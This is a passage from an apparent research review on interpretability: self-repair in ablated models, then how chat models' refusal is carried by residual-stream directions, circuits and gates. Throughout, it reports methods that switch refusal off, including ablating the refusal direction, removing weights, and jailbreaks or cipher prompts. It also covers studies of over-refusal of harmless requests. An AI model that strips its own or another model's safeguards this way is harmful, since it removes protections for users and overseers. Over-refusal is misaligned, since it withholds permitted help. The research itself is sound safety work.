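Here "own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no signal. This contribution must come from information that reached the part by other routes. The slope γ shows how much of the core's signal passes through the part to the answer. If γ is positive, the part passes the signal on, and the researchers call it a relay. If γ is negative, the part works against the signal, and they call it a counterweight. The table above describes a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.

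On this account, neither number changes when an experimenter damages the core, so the part responds to a smaller λ by the same rule as before. A counterweight that rises from −0.5 to 0.5 is still following the same line as in the intact model, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on.

### What the four models showed

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later parts to test from the weights alone, before running any doses. They looked for neurons, and directions within attention heads, that strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The core could reach 81 of these, and 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

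The next table gives the fitted contribution of one prominent counterweight in each model, in logits, averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Intact (λ = 1) | Core signal removed (λ = 0) | Core signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

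When the core's signal is removed, all four neurons still oppose the right answer, but less strongly. An experimenter would record this change as repair, even though none of the neurons takes over the core's function. Gemma's neuron clearly supports the right answer only when the signal is reversed, and Qwen's does so only when the signal goes beyond its natural range.

Another neuron in Mistral looks much more like a backup. Its fitted line has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core's signal is removed. Its behaviour still fits a straight line quite well, and it looks dormant in the intact model only because two steady influences on it happen to cancel.

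The slopes are related to the models' fixed weights. For each later part, the researchers measured how closely the directions it reads align with the direction the core writes. Within each model, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. The alignment doesn't predict whether a part is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as well with the part's contribution in the intact model, so it can't show that the weights encode the slope in particular.

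In at least Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, these parts restored a larger share of the margin lost to the swap in the base model than in the post-trained one. In Qwen, they restored 22 to 27% in the base model and 9 to 10% in the instruction-trained one. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases the researchers checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because a deletion shortens the final vector, while a swap replaces the core's output with another real value and need not shorten it.

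### How straight are the lines?

The count of 68 out of 81 includes every part whose slope was reliably different from zero, whether or not its response was straight. The evidence for straightness comes from a separate test, in which Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the responses at ½ and −½.

The lines accounted for 65 to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. The typical error was 9% of a part's range of response. A part that stayed flat and then jumped would usually have produced larger errors, so the result is good evidence against sharp switches in most of the parts tested.

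The evidence for a straight line in particular is weaker. Curves through the same three points had about a sixth of the straight lines' prediction error, by the paper's measure, though the curvature was small and changed the slopes by less than their margins of error. Beyond λ = −1, most responses flattened out and the lines no longer fitted. Zero ablation often lands in that region, so the law can't predict how much repair it will cause.

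The range of cases is also narrow. All the findings from the four larger models come from one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and cover only parts with a recognisable effect on the vocabulary. A part that works by changing where a later head attends might have no such effect and so be missed. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore applies only to the selected parts, and the ratio for the models as a whole is unknown.

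Ahmad and colleagues suggest that their account might also explain other cases, including the partial return of refusals after someone deletes a refusal direction, but they haven't tested this. Their method is hard to apply to the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used, because most sentences have no natural partner from which to define a dose. Uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise in that earlier study, but LayerNorm still plays a role, and different cases may have different causes.

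### Do dedicated backups exist?

Ahmad and colleagues ran the most direct test of the original backups on GPT-2 small. They took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names between prompts. Ten heads were late enough to respond, and the seven that followed the law were all counterweights. These seven included the copy-suppressing head 10.7, which had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. They also included five of the seven backup heads among the ten, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

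The three exceptions are less serious than they look. Two are backup heads that didn't respond measurably to the swap. The third, the other negative name mover (head 11.10), had a curved response. It reads the core largely through head 10.7, and its response became almost straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

These fits are somewhat fragile. Measurements from the intact model account for more than a third of the weight. When the researchers refitted without those measurements, two of the reachable heads no longer qualified, and one head that the swap cannot reach qualified.

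A larger difficulty is that the swap changes only the parts of the name movers' outputs that differ between the two prompts. The shared part, which might include a sign that some name has been copied, stays in place at every dose. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads respond to something other than the name's output direction. If those heads respond to the shared part, the swap would barely affect them, however strongly they react when the name movers are deleted. This could be why their slopes are so small.

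When Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, which also removes the shared component, the backup heads stood out clearly. They have since applied their method to eight models besides GPT-2, from six architecture families. Their score doesn't show whether a part's importance grew gradually or suddenly.

Ahmad and colleagues claim that the reported backups are the release of a connection already active in the intact model. This is well supported for head 10.7, and plausible but not established for the backup heads. The researchers say their results don't rule out "genuine gating", in which a part has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after a deletion.

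There is little evidence for backup parts whose only function is to replace other parts. The known backup heads do other things in the intact model, and some copy names in ordinary text. It is more accurate to say that several heads can do the same job, and that the output of the earlier ones reduces the contribution of the later ones. This also explains why models trained without dropout have backup heads. The later heads are useful on other texts, so training can produce them even if it never disables any parts.

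An experimenter could test whether that reduction is gradual or has a threshold by scaling down the name movers' *whole* output in small steps on the same prompts, holding the final rescaling fixed, and measuring each backup head's contribution at every step.

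## Refusal as a direction inside the model

In GPT-2 small, several heads can supply the missing name, so deleting three of them barely changes the answer. In chat models, by contrast, refusal of harmful requests at first seemed to depend on a single direction in the residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

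Later researchers have found many directions that affect refusal, and different ones for different kinds of refusal, so a single direction is not the whole mechanism.

### The difference between two averages

To compute the direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the residual stream at the same layer and token position for every request, average each set, and subtract:

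refusal direction = (average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests).

Anything the harmful and harmless requests have in common, such as being short instructions in English, cancels out, leaving a single vector that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one.

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the direction causes refusal. Removing it from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, which suggests that the signal along this direction is necessary for refusal. Adding it made models refuse 100 harmless requests that they would normally answer, including one about the benefits of yoga, so the signal also seems to be sufficient.

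Neither result shows what the direction represents. A difference between averages includes everything that separates the two sets, which could be harm, danger, alarming vocabulary or the refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their finding an "existence proof".

A single direction may matter so much partly because it acts where the model carries few independent signals. Reblitz-Richardson examined the token position just before the reply begins, where a chat model commits to an answer. In four models, the activations there varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, although the vectors have thousands of entries. At positions inside the request, the number of effective dimensions was above 33 in the three models with reported values. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgements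 almost unchanged.

The result does not hold for every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose removal stopped refusals on new requests. Removing the direction taken from the end of the prompt changed only 4% of those refusals. The model's written reasoning can also lead it to refuse or comply, so its decision is not settled when the prompt ends.

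### Do different kinds of refusal share a mechanism?

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

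Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The researchers chose test requests so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Whichever direction they added, Gemma refused at least 92% of both. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen-7B's refusals at about 50% and raised Llama-3-8B's only to 65–70%. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it say that it didn't understand, and others produced warnings about harm.

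Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal stopped 70 to 87% of refusals of harmful requests in the three models. Directions derived from a single kind usually stopped far fewer, between 0 and 14% in Gemma. Those low figures are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' result, or with Joad and colleagues' own statement that removing their safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The success of the mixed direction is better evidence that the kinds of refusal have something in common. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of sparse-autoencoder features that all the kinds share, with more specialised features shaping the wording.

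A small calculation shows how one direction could affect several kinds of refusal. Suppose two kinds have perpendicular signals, **a** and **b**, each of length 1, and that the mixed direction lies halfway between them. Removing it from an activation that contains only **a** leaves

½**a** − ½**b**.

If one later part adds the two signals, it now receives ½ − ½ = 0, and the refusal disappears. If separate parts read **a** and **b**, the one that reads **a** still receives half its signal. The 70 to 87% figure is consistent with one part reading both, although halving a signal might also be enough to stop many refusals.

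Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined the same question in Gemma-2-9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart. Removing features aligned with the harmful-request direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused 100% of questions about itself. Removing features aligned with the other direction lowered refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

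The drop to 35% is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms because it mostly reflects a change of wording. The model largely stopped using the language of refusal without starting to answer. According to a language model used as a judge, formal refusals of these questions fell from 65% to 40% of replies, while evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%. Only the remaining 10% were neither.

The direction for harmful requests also affects the model's wording. When Khindkar and Povarova added it to questions about the model, the model still refused, but words about harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was about 1 to 2. In a related test on harmless questions, the model called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

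Khindkar and Povarova favour the view that the model refuses harmful requests and questions about itself through two separate circuits, rather than through two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. They base this on the finding that the features for each kind of refusal have their effects at different depths in the network. The evidence is weak, since most of the tests that removed features used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind. Removing the features for harmful requests near the end of the network also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as we would expect if both kinds of refusal shared a final stage.

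### Refusal cones

Even for harmful requests alone, directions other than the difference between averages can also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) defined a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They then searched for directions that meet this definition.

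They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ,

where the **b**s are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. With one **b** the cone is a single ray, and with two it is a wedge. The λs can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The effect weakened as dimensions were added, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than small ones.

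The directions in a cone might all act on one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Removing one direction leaves the stream's component along a perpendicular one unchanged at that layer, but later layers then compute from an altered stream and may write less of the second direction. The researchers observed this in Gemma-2-2B whichever of the two directions they removed.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the model's activations and the other at any layer. Several directions came close to passing and still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several of these directions together stopped more refusals than removing one, but removing several mean-difference directions from different layers did not. The independent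 directions therefore seem to affect different parts of the refusal process.

This is good evidence that refusal can fail in more than one way, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same example replies, which they had produced with the mean-difference direction. A search through thousands of dimensions may find many ways of pushing a model towards those replies, including some the model rarely uses. The researchers partly answered this objection by finding text that, when added to a request, greatly weakened one of the independent directions in the activations. Inputs can therefore affect that direction, but the researchers optimised this text to do so, and ordinary requests may not.

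The search also produced a more precise direction than the mean difference. Removing the mean-difference direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The mean-difference direction evidently contains something that matters for answering truthfully as well as for refusing.

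### Mistaken refusal

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For instance, a model might decline to translate an alarming sentence. If a single direction controlled all refusals, these mistaken refusals would depend on the same direction as correct ones.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared two interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. They removed either the general refusal direction, computed from harmful requests, or signals specific to each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

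| Type of refusal | Before | General direction removed | Task-specific method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Mistaken refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |

Removing the general direction reduced correct refusals by 45 percentage points and mistaken ones by 30. Maskey and colleagues conclude that one direction controls refusal of harmful requests but not mistaken refusal. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because removing the general direction still eliminated more than half of the mistaken refusals. The task-specific method was more selective, but it also eliminated more than half of the correct refusals.

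The researchers attribute the difference to where the requests lie in the model's activation space. By the middle layers, activations group mainly by task. A mistakenly refused translation request differs from other translation requests only by a small shift, whose direction depends on the task. In a larger set of prompts, the model mistakenly refused 37% of translation requests but only 0.5% of requests to shuffle the words of a sentence. Refusal therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the text the model has to work on.

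Maskey and colleagues measured how well one direction can replace many. They computed a direction for each task, then calculated how much of the whole set the best single direction captured.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The gap is large only in Llama. In the other two models, one direction summarises mistaken refusals nearly as well as correct ones, so the evidence that the two kinds of refusal have different geometry comes mainly from Llama. The removal experiments also used Llama, with 48 mistaken refusals in the dataset.

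No single attention head seems to cause the mistaken refusals. The researchers replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output on a request the model had answered. Even the most effective replacements reversed only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals and none of the ten refusals of harmful requests. A small group of heads could still be responsible, because replacing one head's output can miss a mechanism that has backups.

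### Is refusal a localised gate?

A direction can be present at many layers, so finding one doesn't show where in the network refusal happens. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether refusal is a gate at a particular depth, with intact abilities behind it. They worked with weights instead of activations. Removing a certain set of weights, spread over the whole model, disables refusal, and they checked whether removing only the ones in a few consecutive layers would have the same effect.

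They set the criteria beforehand. A run counted as a gate if it covered at most a quarter of the layers. It counted as reproducing the full effect if the harmfulness score of the model's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.05 of the score after the full removal.

To narrow the search, the researchers test the first and second halves of the model separately. If one half reproduces the effect, they split it in two and test again, and they continue until neither part reproduces the effect alone. They then trim the last run of layers that worked, one layer at a time from each end, for as long as the effect remains. If neither half of the model works at the start, the mechanism may span the middle, so they test every run of consecutive layers half the length of the model. If one of those runs works, they look for a quarter-length run inside it.

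They ran the same search on a second set of weights. Removing these weights makes the model worse at writing harmful text once it has stopped refusing. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Model | Layers | Shortest run found for refusal | Shortest run found for harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–15 (16% of layers) | 2–17 (50%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 24–29 (12%) | None up to half the model |
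| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 40–46 (11%) | None up to half the model |

Refusal met the criterion in all three models, but harmful text did not meet it in any. In Llama, removal within the best quarter-length window lowered the harmful text score only from 0.67 to 0.61, while the full removal lowered it to 0.35. The weights behind harmful text make up roughly 0.0005 to 0.001% of the model, but they are spread over much of its depth. Different harms share these weights. For example, removing the ones found from malware requests also reduced hate speech.

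The comparison may exaggerate the contrast. For refusal, the researchers used an existing method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own alternative. A few layers might contain enough of that larger set to disable refusal, while a sparser set would need more layers. The search also stops at one successful run, so it doesn't rule out others.

Another part of the hypothesis is that the abilities behind the gate are intact. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful text, models refused far more, even when asked only to explain why a request was harmful. Qwen2.5-14B's refusals of such questions rose from 1% to 99%. When the researchers bypassed the refusals, the model could still explain, so the ability was evidently mostly intact, although the quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a five-point scale.

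Removing refusal did more damage. With the method used in the layer search, the quality of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations fell to 2.4. One explanation was that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. The share of harmful requests that the model recognised as harmful fell from 99% to 18%. With the researchers' own, sparser method, explanation quality was 3.7 and the share recognised was 63%. At least in this model, then, some of the weights that support refusal also support reasoning about harm, so refusal is not simply a gate in front of otherwise intact abilities.

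### Where causes meet and where the decision is made

The refusal direction may be like the wire to an alarm bell. Cutting the wire silences the bell whichever sensor was triggered, and sending a current down it rings the bell even when no sensor was triggered, but neither test locates the sensors or the part that decides when to ring. Similarly, several signals in the model could add to the refusal direction, and later parts could respond only to the total. Removing the direction would then stop refusals whatever their cause, and adding it would produce refusals even without those signals.

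This would explain why such a simple intervention works on such a varied behaviour. But the decision to refuse could still be made in an earlier part of the model, perhaps one that responds to a separate signal for harm, or in later parts. Reblitz-Richardson similarly argues that the ease of removing refusal doesn't show what the decision was based on. Removing the direction also changes what models report about their own states, so it affects more than refusal.

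Some causes of refusal may act as substitutes for others. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to refusal only after earlier features are suppressed. A feature that is inactive on every ordinary harmful request adds nothing to the averages used to compute the refusal direction, so researchers can't detect it from that direction.

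*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives the clearest evidence that refusal can begin in one place and take effect in another. In the paper's multilingual model, a single push towards "harmful" at layer 10 raised the log-probability of a refusal there by 1.7 nats, but the gain faded within about two layers. Repeating the push for every token the model wrote recovered about 65% of the refusal behaviour.

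## How recognising harm leads to refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then turn that recognition into a refusal. The refusal direction can mix these two steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by studying requests that models get wrong.

### Two signals at two positions

Chat software surrounds a user's request with template tokens, which mark where the request ends and the reply begins. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary for the forum LessWrong, reports that models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the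 last token of the template.

A model's activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and, at the end of the template, by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer had activations close to those of refused harmful requests at the first position, but closer to those of answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused had activations close to those of answered harmless requests at the first position, but closer to those of refused harmful requests at the second.

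Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position by subtracting averages, the same method used for the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the directions represented different things. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

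That unchanged "No" is hard to interpret, because the refusal direction might promote the word "No" regardless of whether the model represents the cake as harmful. A reader raised a related objection on LessWrong, and the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. Another example from Zhao and colleagues supports this. The model correctly answered "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

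The evidence for the harmfulness direction varies by model. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that made the push the same size as that of a random direction.

The harm and refusal signals can be separate and still rise and fall together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured both with Zhao and colleagues' method. Requests that the model refused scored 6.3 to 8.3 on the refusal direction, while requests that it answered scored 2.5 to 3.1, in units of the spread among ordinary harmless prompts. The harm direction separated the two groups in much the same way. Many requests that a model answers may therefore have a weaker harm signal to begin with.

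Some interventions reduce refusal even though the model still recognises harm. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal. They also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals, and proposes fine-tuning models to link the harm and refusal directions.

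### The search for a gate

Frank looked for the parts of the model that connect recognition to refusal. The main search had four stages and used Qwen3-8B with up to 120 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a politically sensitive question and an ordinary one of the same form.

Frank first used direct logit attribution to rank all 1,152 attention heads by how much more they favoured refusal words on the sensitive prompt. The top heads were near the end of the network, while head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17) ranked 292nd.

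The second stage tested whether each head passes on the model's detection of sensitive content. Frank found the direction in each head's activation that best matched the detection signal, and subtracted five times the activation's component along that direction. This turns a component *c* into *c* − 5*c* = −4*c*, which reverses and enlarges the signal instead of deleting it. Ahmad and colleagues' warning about uncontrolled doses applies here. Frank then measured how much more probable the ordinary prompt's answer became on the sensitive prompt. Changing L22.H7, the head with the largest effect, closed 8.8% of the gap between the two prompts. L17.H17 ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

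In the third stage, Frank swapped the activations of the ten highest-ranked heads between prompts. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the ordinary prompt's answer, which is higher when the model finds that answer less likely. Averaged over pairs,

gap = ℓ(sensitive prompt) − ℓ(ordinary prompt)

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's ordinary activation)] / gap

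sufficiency = [ℓ(ordinary, with the head's sensitive activation) − ℓ(ordinary)] / gap.

L17.H17 had the strongest combination of the two, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. Frank tested whether chance could explain this by randomly reversing the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, and no reversal gave a result as strong. The effect is probably real, but swapping the head closes only about 1% of the gap. A head can be "necessary" in this sense even if the model still refuses without it.

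Frank set the gate's output to zero and measured how much six later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, contributed to refusal. Five contributed less. The sixth, L22.H6, contributed more, and its increase was about two thirds the size of L22.H7's decrease. In a small control on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later contributions by 10.5%. Removing each of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

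Frank repeated the four stages in two other models.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The attention patterns of the Qwen heads also fit this account. The detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, just before the gate. The gate attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on ordinary ones. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens, so they probably get information about the topic from earlier parts.

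The search could have missed a stronger gate, because Frank swapped only ten heads and chose them by the second stage. There are also routes other than the gate. When Frank measured effects along the detection direction, swapping the most important MLP layers had an average effect of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate.

### Refusing without the gate

Removing the gate hardly affects whether a model refuses. In an automated test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both with and without its gate. Frank also had 198 of Phi-4-mini's replies, 33 for each condition, labelled by people who didn't know which heads had been altered.

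| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Refusal in Phi depends on a group of attention heads spread over several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, however, altering all the selected heads lowered refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

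The best evidence that a gate can start a refusal comes from requests written in a cipher. Frank taught Phi a letter-substitution cipher in the prompt and then gave it 120 harmful requests written in it. Phi mostly treated them as puzzles and refused none. When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the uncoded version of each request, Phi refused 58. An automated check counted these refusals, and nobody verified them by hand. If the count is roughly right, the gate's signal is often sufficient to cause a refusal, although Phi doesn't need it to refuse uncoded requests. This fits the gate being one of several routes to refusal.

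The same test on Qwen produced no refusals, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts in their uncoded form. Most of the prompts that Frank used in the main search for Qwen's gate therefore did not make Qwen refuse, so the scores from that search mainly measure a shift away from the ordinary answer. The gate may help to start several kinds of guarded response, including refusal.

Individual heads may also matter less in larger models. In each of four pairs of models from the same family, the most influential head in the second stage had a smaller effect in the larger model.

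### The same recognition, different responses

If a separate step connects recognition to response, models that recognise the same content should be able to respond to it differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested this with questions about topics the Chinese government censors.

A probe that separates political prompts from ordinary ones proves little on its own. Frank's probe reached 100% accuracy even with randomly shuffled labels, because there were only 48 prompts and each activation had thousands of entries. A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. Probes reached 94 to 100% accuracy on this test in eight models, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance. The models therefore have some general signal for politically sensitive content.

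The models' responses had little in common. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave propaganda in 78% of its Chinese answers, and Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%. Yi-1.5-9B also detected the topic, but it refused none of the questions in English and 6% in Chinese. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 questions in English but refused about a fifth of them in Chinese, so even a single model can respond to the same topics differently depending on the language.

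Removing the direction for political sensitivity stopped refusals in all the models tested, which shows that the signal affects the response. The removal was evidently less reliable at producing accurate answers. Qwen3-8B then gave wrong events or dates in 72% of its answers, for example by describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Frank writes that the other three models mostly answered accurately afterwards, but over 32 answers the accurate share rose only from 47% to 53%, and the evasive share fell from 19% to 12.5%.

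Counting refusals also misses much of what this step does. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the Chinese questions. The later Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the highest possible score for following the government's account.

### What refusal depends on in four models

Frank looked for the parts that connect recognising harm to refusing, while Reblitz-Richardson studied what information passes through that connection. The table gives the full results of the OLMo-3 experiment described earlier. Each result is a share of the effect of a full swap between harmful and harmless requests.

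| Moral directions swapped | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson found that one rule fits the refusal column closely:

effect on refusal ≈ the smaller of 0.25 and the effect on judgement.

On this account, refusal uses the same moral content as judgement up to a limit, and the content within that limit is mostly about harm. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral directions, swapping the rest still changed refusal about half as much as before, but this effect was almost too small to measure, so it is weak evidence.

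Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, leaving two thirds unexplained. Swapping all 16 moral directions reproduced even less, because much of the harm direction lies outside them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusal in OLMo-3 uses little of the model's moral knowledge, but weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim that refusal depends on a signal for harm. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded set.

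Other models gave different results.

| Model | Moral directions, effect on refusal | Moral directions, effect on judgement | Harm direction, effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Removing the refusal direction from Llama lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 did not lower its accuracy. Qwen's figure for refusal is between those of the other two models, and 19 pairs of requests were too few to tell whether its refusals use less moral content than its judgements.

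The response also becomes fixed at different depths in different models. In Llama, inserting activations from a harmless request at layers below 15 lowered the refusal signal, but inserting them at layer 16 did not, so the response seems to be fixed by then. In OLMo-3, the equivalent swap still lowered the signal at layer 16.

GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning can change whether it refuses a request. When Reblitz-Richardson began the reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all 7 requests. When the reasoning began with an excuse for a harmful request, the model complied with 6 of 10, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat. Part of the connection between harm and refusal in this model therefore runs through text that people can read. During the written reasoning, the refusal direction was moderately aligned with the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.49, compared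 with 0.13 for the remaining moral directions.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured which parts of OLMo-3 write the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. MLP blocks supplied 38% of it. The largest head supplied about 12% of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten simply copied a harm signal. These results don't conflict with Frank's account, because the analysis finds the parts that write refusal and could miss an earlier head that triggers them. But they do suggest that Frank's amplifiers are only a small sample of the parts involved.

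### Where the refusal circuit comes from

Reblitz-Richardson argues that post-training builds refusal almost from scratch, citing the low cosine, 0.155, between OLMo-3's refusal direction and its precursor in the base model. That is about twice what unrelated directions would produce, so the base model does contain a weak precursor. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into a stable form, but its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it did not gradually turn into that direction.

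*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, based on experiments with the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These models already refused 16 to 48% of harmful requests. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained a mask that sorts its MLP neurons into two sets. They trained it so that the model would refuse when only the first set was active and give harmful answers when that set was switched off. A penalty kept the first set small, at less than 1% of the neurons.

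On a different collection of harmful requests, the model refused every time with only the refusal set in place and never refused without it. On another test, removing the set increased the share of harmful requests the models answered, from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

These results show that a refusal circuit can be assembled from neurons in a base model. It is less clear what the base model normally uses, because the researchers trained the masks to produce exactly this division. Scores on harmful requests also can't show whether the refusal set recognises harm, since a set that made the model refuse everything would score 100% too.

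Separate searches of the same model found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average, though this is far more than the roughly 0.4% expected for random sets of the same size. Yu and colleagues take the differences between the sets to mean that the model contains several redundant refusal circuits. Alternatively, the sets may share a smaller core of neurons that can be combined with many different others to satisfy the training objective.

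The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they studied different models and measured different things. A direction in the residual stream can change almost completely while many of the same neurons remain involved, because training can alter what those neurons respond to and what they write to the stream. When Yu and colleagues followed Llama-3-8B through the first steps of safety training, the refusal set gradually changed but still overlapped by about 60% with the base model's.

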